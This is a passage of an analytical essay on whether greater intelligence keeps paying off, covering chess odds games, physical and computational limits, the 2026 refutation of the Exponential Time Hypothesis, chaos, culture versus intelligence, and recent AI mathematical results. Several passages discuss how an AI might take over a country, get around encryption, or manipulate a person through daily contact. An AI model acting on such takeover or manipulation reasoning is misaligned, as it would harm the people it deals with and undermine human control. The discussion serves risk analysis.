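Intelligence can in some ways do more in the real world than in a closed game like chess. An AI that began with few resources could try to earn money to buy more, or persuade its opponents' supporters to change sides, whereas a chess player can't buy more pieces or recruit the opponent's. Business and war also have far more possible strategies than chess, so people may have overlooked more of the good ones.

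But chess also gives the engine advantages it wouldn't have elsewhere. Both sides can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can easily practise millions of times. An AI trying to take over a country couldn't practise that way, and its human opponents could change the rules by cutting off its power or asking others for help.

People can learn from repeated defeats too. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day, and *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how a player found an old opening that beat the engine. Learning this way works in chess because the player can always start another game, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear that humanity would not get a second attempt.

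The most important difference is that Leela has an opponent who makes mistakes. A contributor to *Queen for Knight challenge* points out that the person's advantage is so large that Leela can't even draw unless the person blunders. The games are therefore better evidence about negotiation, fraud or war than about medicine, where there is no opponent who might get careless when short of time. Computer security also favours the AI, because programmers' mistakes remain in the code until someone finds them.

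## Limits set by physics, computation and chaos

Everyone in this dispute accepts that some things are impossible at any level of intelligence. An AI that can beat a chess master after starting without a rook still cannot send a message faster than light. People disagree about how close these limits are to human ability. A limit a million times above human ability would hardly constrain AI for a long time, but one just above it would support the view that more intelligence soon stops helping.

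### Energy, matter and light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer needs to erase a bit, which means resetting it to 0 without keeping any record of what it was. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would pay for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

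Nobody knows how close the brain comes to this limit, because nobody knows how much it computes. Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The central estimates run from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second, a ten-thousandfold range. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, but doesn't rule out figures far above the range. One arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip also erases many bits. If we suppose that it erases 1,000, the comparison looks like this:

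| Brain's operations a second | Equivalent erasures a second | Most that 20 watts allows, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ | 7,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ | 70 |

So a computer with the brain's energy supply could probably do much more than a brain before it reached Landauer's limit, though we can't say whether it could do 70 times as much or 700,000 times as much. A machine can also use more than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run every step backwards might avoid most of this energy use, although engineers have built such machines only on a small scale.

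Quantum mechanics also limits how fast matter can compute. Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. He converted all the mass into energy with E = mc² and divided by Planck's constant. Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information a region can hold, given its size and energy. For a kilogram of matter inside a sphere ten centimetres in radius, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. Even if each stored ten bits, Bekenstein's limit would be more than 10²⁶ times the brain's total. Engineers will run into problems with heat and materials long before they reach either limit.

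The speed of light is a more practical constraint. Light could cross a 15-centimetre brain in half a nanosecond, while the fastest nerve signals take more than a millisecond. A machine of that size could therefore send signals across itself about 2.5 million times faster than a brain does. But a signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, that would feel like 11 minutes. If such a mind were spread across several continents, its parts would have to do most of their thinking separately.

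### When each extra choice doubles the work

Suppose a caterer is choosing dishes for a party. Each guest has three wishes, such as "serve fish, leave out the nuts, or serve cake", and is happy if at least one is met. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether any menu would make every guest happy 3-SAT. Each dish is a variable that can be in or out, so every extra dish doubles the number of possible menus.

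Here is how long it would take to try every menu on a computer that checks a trillion a second, and on one that is a million times faster:

| Dishes | Ordinary computer | Million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 second | A millionth of a second |
| 60 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 80 | 38,000 years | 13 days |
| 100 | 40 billion years | 38,000 years |

The faster machine can handle only about 20 more dishes in the same time, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available to AI, after allowing for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply computing power by ten billion, enough for 33 more dishes.

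Some critics conclude that even a very powerful AI wouldn't achieve much more than people do. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reconstructs their argument that most tasks calling for intelligence are like the computational problem 3-SAT, so the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gains only slightly more from doing so. It quotes Ramez Naam, who points out that chemists still find molecules hard to model, even though a dollar buys them trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s.

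Gwern replies that the usual proofs of difficulty concern the worst possible case and the exact best answer, and that real tasks seldom require either. One famous hard problem is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 points. By 2007 they had also found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An error of that size would add less than five kilometres to a 10,000-kilometre delivery route.

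People can also change a problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot that gets lost easily will do better if its owner paints lines on the floor. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that, to defeat humanity, robots would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not a perfect method for solving hard problems.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks hard problems limit intelligence to a level just above human ability. But it doesn't show that extra computing always helps much, and one experiment suggests that it may not. In that experiment, described in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the chess engine Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-finished games. It was no more likely to find one of the best moves when it examined 2³⁰ possible positions than when it examined 2²³, 128 times fewer.

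The experiment measured only the returns to searching more positions with the same program. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, because it was better at judging which ones were promising. And by the paper's own account, a player who found a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

Encryption is an important exception to Gwern's reply, because a nearly correct key decrypts nothing and designers deliberately choose hard cases. But an AI may not have to break the encryption, and could look for ways around it instead. Gwern lists ways America's National Security Agency has got around good encryption, including planting hardware in computers on their way to customers and using legal orders to obtain keys.

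### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, most computer scientists would have said that no algorithm could do fundamentally better on 3-SAT than the doubling table suggests. The more famous question of whether P equals NP, which is still open, helps explain what changed. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the set in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. A caterer can easily check a menu by asking each guest in turn, so 3-SAT is in NP. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others.

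The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It holds that for some number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, this minimum would grow by about 7% with each extra variable. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) adds that as clauses are allowed to contain more variables, the best possible algorithm gets ever closer to trying every assignment of true and false to the variables.

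OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false on 26 October, along with a version that a computer had checked. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), SETH implies ETH, so both are false. The new algorithms can even count the solutions, and the main part of their running time is

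2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O hides a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so each extra variable eventually adds less than any fixed percentage to the work. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would fall to half of n only when n reached 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

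Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the saving comes from. Anthropic's method turns the problem into a network in which each node has a table of numbers and every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. To count the solutions, it has to add up a product of table entries for every possible combination of strings. It avoids doing this directly in three steps:

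1. It replaces the condition that two nodes agree about their shared string with an exact sum of simpler terms, some of them negative.
2. It merges the nodes into groups, which makes each term cheaper to calculate.
3. It treats the groups as the nodes of a new network and starts again.

Each extra round squares the number of nodes needed and multiplies the exponent by about 0.71, so halving the exponent takes two rounds. If the method starts with 1,000 nodes, the first halving requires 10¹² nodes and the second requires 10⁴⁸.

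Anthropic's method will never be useful in practice. Majdoddin improved it and estimates that the improved version would overtake the best existing algorithms for general 3-SAT at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. Majdoddin also proves, using a simplified model of the computation required, that no method built on the same kind of grid can beat those algorithms below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a practical version would need a new idea. OpenAI's method is no more practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it just tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

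### What fell and what still stands

The refutation removed the support for hundreds of other results. For instance, ETH implied that no method of finding k mutual friends among n people is much faster than checking roughly n^k groups. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true, though the proofs no longer establish them.

Some other problems became easier in theory, including choosing the largest set of guests among whom no two know each other. The shortest-route problem did not, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives a similar reason for problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network. A natural way to record the connections is to list one neighbour for each point, which takes about log n bits per point when there are n points. The translation therefore needs about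 n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to offer any improvement.

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a slightly weaker hypothesis in 1990 that could replace ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that it amounts to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this. With a million variables and c = 0.99, the bound is about 2^871,000 steps, which is as impractical as 2^1,000,000. Brunner and colleagues also find that many of the old results hold under this hypothesis with tiny changes to their exponents.

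| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ETH | False |
| SETH | False |
| Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis | Open |
| P ≠ NP | Open |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | True |

AI also found the proof in the last row. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November. They show that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, has no short procedure that uses only additions and multiplications. In October OpenAI used AI to find a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, and in November it used AI to prove this exponent optimal for methods built from basic arithmetic. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger at Computational Complexity, writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove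 this.

So greater intelligence can reveal that a supposed limit is false or that it is real. Gasarch had earlier given two reasons, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), for believing that P ≠ NP: many people have failed to find a fast method for 3-SAT, and such a method would also solve every other problem in NP. He finds the second reason more compelling. The first looks weaker now, because people had also failed for decades to find the kind of algorithm that refuted ETH.

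Whether P equals NP may matter less for AI than it once seemed to. Fortnow says in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real problems for which we would still need P to equal NP. Existing programs for 3-SAT solve many large practical cases, and he expects the new algorithm will never beat them.

### What no program can decide

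Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules that a program could list and that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing similarly proved that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. These limits would apply to a superintelligence, but they don't imply that its abilities would be close to ours. Some philosophers have argued that people can see truths that no machine could prove, but to do so reliably we would have to know that our own reasoning is consistent, and we often make mistakes. Despite the halting problem, it is possible to prove that particular programs stop, and an AI that needed reliable software could write only programs it knew how to check.

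A person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand, but at one step a second they would need about 32 million years for the 10¹⁵ steps a modern AI chip can do in about a second. Some people conclude from computability theory that no AI could think anything a human couldn't, because the human could run the same program. Gwern answers that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation too, but no such ant will ever exist.

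### Errors that keep doubling

Chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties, is a more serious limit, because it affects things that people already try to predict. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives the example of pinball. Suppose a small ball bounces between round bumpers that are five centimetres in radius and ten centimetres apart. If the ball hits a bumper slightly to one side of the expected place, it meets a slightly different slope and leaves at a different angle. By the time it reaches the next bumper, the error is at least five times as large. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to more than two centimetres after 12 bounces, and by then nobody can predict which way the ball will go.

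A better measurement doesn't help for long. If an error doubles in a fixed time τ, and a prediction becomes useless once the error grows from its starting size e to some size E, the prediction lasts for

τ × log₂(E / e)

If the errors in a forecast double every day, making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement would add about ten more days.

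*Limits of the Technological Singularity* shows how chaos limits prediction, using a simple rule that replaces a number with its square minus 1.9 every second. A forecast that starts from 0.5 with an error of one part in ten billion is useful for 49 seconds. Making the starting value a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only modestly better than people at predicting and planning.

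That conclusion is too broad, because many useful predictions don't involve chaos. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and an engineer can tell whether a bridge will stand without predicting how every molecule in it will move. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) makes the more careful claim that the best possible performance is limited on some tasks but well above human level on others. It notes that even when nobody can predict what a chaotic system will do, people can often predict how frequently it will do each thing, and that a superintelligence might do this better. But in some systems those frequencies also change unpredictably.

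### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather is the best-studied case. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, forecasts do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites 2019 research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, regardless of the data.

A fixed limit of this kind is stricter than the doubling formula implies. The formula assumes that better measurements always extend the forecast, but small errors in the atmosphere can grow faster than large ones, because a thunderstorm changes more quickly than a weather system the size of a continent. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, even perfect instruments would add no more than ten days.

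AI has improved forecasts within these limits. Google DeepMind's GenCast, described in *Nature* in December 2024, produces a set of possible forecasts for the next 15 days. It beat the European weather centre's leading system on 97% of 1,320 measures, and needed only about eight minutes on one chip to produce each forecast in the set.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They took another DeepMind model, GraphCast, and adjusted the starting weather conditions it was given until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened as closely as possible. This reduced the average error ten days ahead by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

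Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the right starting point, so their result doesn't mean that anyone can forecast a month ahead. When they gave the adjusted starting points to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked after four days. Much of the original gain therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that flaw would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

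If the 2019 estimate is right, a superintelligence could extend useful daily forecasts by only five or six days beyond the ten that Heninger and Johnson give for current forecasts. Farmers and airlines would benefit from the extra days, but this is an example of a hard limit fairly close to what people can already do.

### Steering without predicting

A mind that can't predict a system may still be able to control it. Gwern quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, a broom balanced on your palm will fall within a second or two if you hold your hand still, and you may not know which way. But you can keep it upright for minutes by watching it and moving your hand, because each correction reduces the error before it has time to grow.

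Readers made the same point in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. One noted that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it and avoid the more chaotic parts of the table. People also use roofs and greenhouses to make the weather matter less. Another reader suggested asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

Chaos can reduce the force needed to steer a system such as the weather, because the effect of a small push grows as fast as a small error. If effects double every day, a push today will have an effect about a billion times larger in 30 days. But choosing the right push is difficult, because any uncertainty about the system grows just as quickly. Whoever makes the push has to know the starting state to within an error smaller than the push itself. Without that knowledge, they can't choose how the push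 will change next month's weather.

Frequent small corrections avoid this problem, but they require continuous access to the system. One reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a chaotic system diverges from your plan when you lose contact with it. Another observed that anything with a faster feedback loop can cancel your influence, even if it is much less intelligent than you. A thermostat, for instance, keeps a room warm without predicting who will open a window.

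Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make it harder for a superintelligence to control someone precisely for a long time. LessWrong readers replied that human manipulators already succeed without precise predictions. An AI that talked to someone every day could keep adjusting its approach, but it would have a harder time controlling someone who stopped talking to it.

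## Whether intelligence or culture made humans powerful

Humans are the only species known to have transformed a planet by thinking, so both sides of the debate use human history as evidence. Some people say that a modest gain in brainpower over other apes gave us control of the world. Others say that individual humans are not very clever, and that our power comes from knowledge built up over thousands of generations. A machine somewhat cleverer than us might gain just as much power again if the first view is right, but if the second is right, its cleverness might matter less than how much it can learn from others.

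### Better brains or more knowledge

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a well-known argument that intelligence made humans powerful. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on us than on them, which he attributes to our somewhat greater intelligence. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, a psychology paper on the origins of human social abilities, the brain in our lineage roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. The gap in power between people and other apes is far more than threefold.

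The timing doesn't fit this reading well. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and steam engines, antibiotics and computers all came in the last 350 years. Human power has grown enormously since farming began, without any comparable change in the brain.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe most of their abilities to what they copy from one another. He gives the example of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which sailed into the Canadian Arctic in 1845. All 129 men died, in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they had not grown up learning to hunt seals through the ice or build snow houses, and they could not work out how to do these things themselves in time.

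*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, makes the same point about arithmetic. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years, and got a better system only when scholars translated Arabic books. The essay concludes that humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in individual intelligence. That goes too far, because researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes and none of them learned to talk. Something about the human brain lets people absorb so much culture.

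A simple model shows how both readings could be partly right. Suppose each generation keeps a share r of what its parents knew and discovers a further amount a. If the older generation knew K, the next one knows

rK + a

Knowledge stops growing when each generation discovers as much as it loses, which happens when K = a / (1 − r).

| Share passed on | Final knowledge if each generation discovers 1 unit | Final knowledge if each discovers 2 units |
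|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 100 | 200 |

Doubling what each generation discovers would double the knowledge a society eventually accumulates, but raising the share of knowledge each generation passes on from 90% to 99% would multiply it by ten. A small change in the brain could therefore have made an enormous difference if it helped people learn from one another. The next small improvement wouldn't necessarily do as much, since books and computers already preserve most of what people write down.

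The model also implies that larger groups should know more, because they contain more people who might discover something. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The pattern was loose, since Yap had fewer people than the Trobriand Islands but more than twice as many kinds of tool. Better tools may also have let populations grow by providing more food. Mark Collard and colleagues studied hunter-gatherers and found that their toolkits depended on the risk of running out of food, while population size had no clear effect.

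### Apes and toddlers

In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested whether people are more intelligent than apes in every way. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning by watching.

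The children and chimpanzees both got roughly two thirds of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children were right about three quarters of the time and the apes about a third. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one social task that used a tube with food inside. The children copied the experimenter's way of opening it, while the apes bit the tube or tried to break it.

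This supports the idea that people are specially equipped to learn from others. But the equal scores on physical tasks are less surprising than they look, because the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their growing up to do, so the result doesn't show that human adults reason about objects no better than chimpanzees. Wobber (2014) gives better evidence because it tracks how these skills develop. It finds that children differ from chimpanzees and bonobos more in social than in physical skills.

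Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons are unfair, because the apes usually grew up in institutions and the children in Western families, where people often point at things. If upbringing explains the gap, we can learn less from the tests about how human brains evolved. That would hardly weaken Henrich's broader case, though, because it would mean that culture affects even what a two-year-old can do.

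The tests may also miss whatever made humans powerful. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored about as well as apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either these animals are about equally intelligent, or the tests are too crude to tell them apart.

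Learning from others may make individuals cleverer over many generations. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to copy each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where they live in similar conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. If something similar happened to our ancestors, intelligence and culture each drove the other's growth, and it makes little sense to attribute human power to only one of them.

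### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Henrich's view also predicts that people can improve a technology without knowing how it works. Derex and three colleagues (2019) tested this with 14 chains of five students in France. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding weights along its four spokes. Before starting, each student after the first saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

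| | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on last attempt | 123.6 metres an hour | 145.7 metres an hour |
| Average score on ten questions about how the wheel works | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains closed about 70% of the gap in only four handovers. Yet the last students understood the wheel no better than the first.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This had no clear effect on the wheel's speed, because most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. The speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and whether the wheel is lopsided. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that mentioned both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, and they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

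The experiment shows that a group can make progress without anyone understanding why, but it doesn't show that understanding is useless. The students didn't choose their designs at random. Olivier Morin, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, points out that they avoided moving the weights in ways that made the wheel worse. Osiurak and Reynaud argue more generally in *The elephant in the room* that researchers have concentrated on social skills such as teaching and imitation and neglected people's ability to reason about tools. Boyd, who also worked on the wheel experiment, accepts that intelligence matters but still thinks the evidence favours culture.

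Someone who worked out the equations for the wheel could have built nearly the best one on the first attempt, while each chain of students took 25 attempts. Working out the equations is harder for a person than it sounds, since training in physics or engineering didn't improve students' scores, but a much better reasoner might do it easily. Human tools may have improved through trial and error because our reasoning was too weak to design them, and a stronger mind might depend less on trial and error.

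### Top earners and gifted children

Another way to study the effects of intelligence is to compare people living in the same country today, since they have access to much the same culture. If greater ability stops improving people's outcomes above a certain level, that might support the view that more intelligence soon brings little benefit.

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average scores generally rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about one person in six reaches. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. The researchers suggest in a University of Amsterdam (2023) announcement that luck and family background probably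 explain much of this.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found the opposite in neighbouring Finland and Norway, studying more than 350,000 men in each. Their results, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), show that average ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Terviö's early draft on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. Still, the average Finnish man in the top 1% of earners scored only at about the 80th percentile of the test.

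The Swedish plateau wouldn't show that extra ability had stopped helping anyway. Suppose salary depends only on ability, and the government then gives €10 million to one man in 100, chosen by lottery. The richest 1% would now have average ability, yet cleverer men would still earn higher salaries. To learn whether extra ability raises income, we need to know how much the ablest people earn, whereas the Swedish study measures how able the top earners are.

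Income is also a poor measure of what intelligence can achieve, because it depends on bargaining power, inheritance and which jobs people want. *Since You're So Rich, You Must* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found no sign that people working in finance had become more talented, though their pay had risen enormously. People whose intelligence creates a lot of value may also receive very little of it. For example, a scientist who discovers a cheap vaccine could save millions of lives and earn less than a bank's lawyer.

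Achievements such as patents are a better measure. Terviö cites research showing that about 7% of Finnish men with the top score for visual reasoning became inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median.

The longest-running evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 gifted Americans since the 1970s. Most of them took the SAT, a university entrance exam, at 12 or 13, so that the hard questions would separate the very able from the exceptionally able. About one child in 200 scores at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part, and about one in 10,000 scores at least 700. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that after 20 years, 30% of those who scored at least 500 and 50% of those who scored at least 700 had earned doctorates, including degrees in law and medicine,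 compared with about 1% of Americans in general.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, compare more than 2,300 people who had been in the top 1% of ability as children. Over 25 years later, the top quarter of this group had done better than the bottom quarter on every measure. *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence?*, published by RIOT IQ, a company that sells IQ tests, reports that the top quarter's odds of earning a doctorate were 3.56 times the bottom quarter's. Their odds of having a patent were 3.01 times as high, and their odds of an income in America's top 5% were 2.31 times as high. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no level beyond which more ability stops mattering.

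*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* finds that, among 1,586 people in the top 1%, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have patents or scientific papers, even when they held the same level of degree. This counts against the explanation that high scores help only by getting people into better universities.

In the comments on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, a reader relays another of Hoel's objections, that 95% of the participants in one of these studies had some form of accelerated schooling. If the highest scorers also got the most help, their achievements partly reflect that help. The objection weakens the estimates, but it doesn't show that ability stops mattering.

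The benefits of intelligence could also continue at every level and still be small. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, a review that finds little consistent evidence for a threshold, cites a correlation of 0.19 between cognitive ability and scientific achievement, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in achievement. That figure is probably an underestimate, because the measures are imprecise and many studies leave out the most gifted people, but most of the variation clearly has other causes.

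We can't learn much about superintelligence from either set of studies, because they cover only the narrow range of human ability. If you had measured water only between 10°C and 30°C, you would know that heating it makes it warmer, but you wouldn't know that it boils at 100°C. Nobody has observed a mind far beyond the best human one, so the returns to intelligence might level off soon after the human range even if they keep rising within it, or start to rise again even if they seem flat. Test scores also only rank people against one another, and don't measure how much more capable one person's thinking is than another's.

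### What each reading implies for AI

If a small gain in intelligence made humans powerful, a machine with a similar lead over us might come to control our future as we control that of gorillas. But people have libraries, police forces and armies to resist with, which gorillas never had.

If humans became powerful mainly through culture, AI could still become very powerful. A person spends about 20 years in education and learns a tiny part of what humanity knows, while a language model learns from a large share of everything people have written. AI systems can also pass on their discoveries almost perfectly and at once. If a human generation takes 25 years and an AI generation takes a day, 100 rounds of discovery and copying would take people 2,500 years and AI 100 days.

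*Limits to Learning* disputes that comparison's assumption that AI can discover something new every day. It argues that once a system has learned everything that others know, it has to try things out to learn more. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days by playing against itself, because the game's rules let it produce as many practice games as it needed. An AI designing a better battery would have to rely on physical tests.

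The essay's thought experiment is a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to every research paper from the next 50 years. Most people would probably take the papers, but writing them takes intelligence. If smarter minds could make the same discoveries in five years, intelligence would be very valuable, even though the papers would be more useful to any one reader. AI has already sped up discovery in mathematics, which doesn't require physical experiments.

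The wheel experiment also suggests that shared blind spots could slow down copies of an AI. If the copies all start with the same mistaken theory, they may explore fewer designs, as the students who inherited a theory did. Developers could reduce this risk by training the copies on different data or rewarding them for trying unusual ideas.

Researchers could test how much AI depends on trial and error by repeating the wheel experiment with AI models of different abilities. They would give each model the same unfamiliar device, the same records of earlier attempts and the same number of trials. If the more capable models needed far fewer trials, that would suggest better reasoning can replace much of what people had to learn by experience and pass on through culture. If all the models needed about the same number of trials, and progressed faster only when they could see one another's results,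 Henrich's reading would look more relevant to AI. The device would have to be unlike anything in the models' training data. Otherwise, a model might succeed at once only because people had already done the experiments.

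## What current AI systems can and cannot do

By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations, but the best of them still failed at more than half of the freelance projects in one large test. The mathematical and freelance results are evidence about different parts of the dispute, so it matters what people contributed to each result, how others checked it and what each test measures.

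### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 follow no obvious pattern, but mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any number x. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis implies that this estimate is never off by much more than √x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,263, well below √x, which is a million. Computers can check individual values of x, but showing that the bound holds for every x requires a proof.

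On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. Alpöge had steered the work towards combining two different ideas that already worked on a simplified problem. Claude then went well beyond this, making tens of suggestions that Alpöge found astonishing. One was to chain together about √X copies of a known construction when studying the primes up to X, or about 1,000 copies for the primes up to a million.

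The human contribution was therefore large. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to an article summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

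Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
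2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

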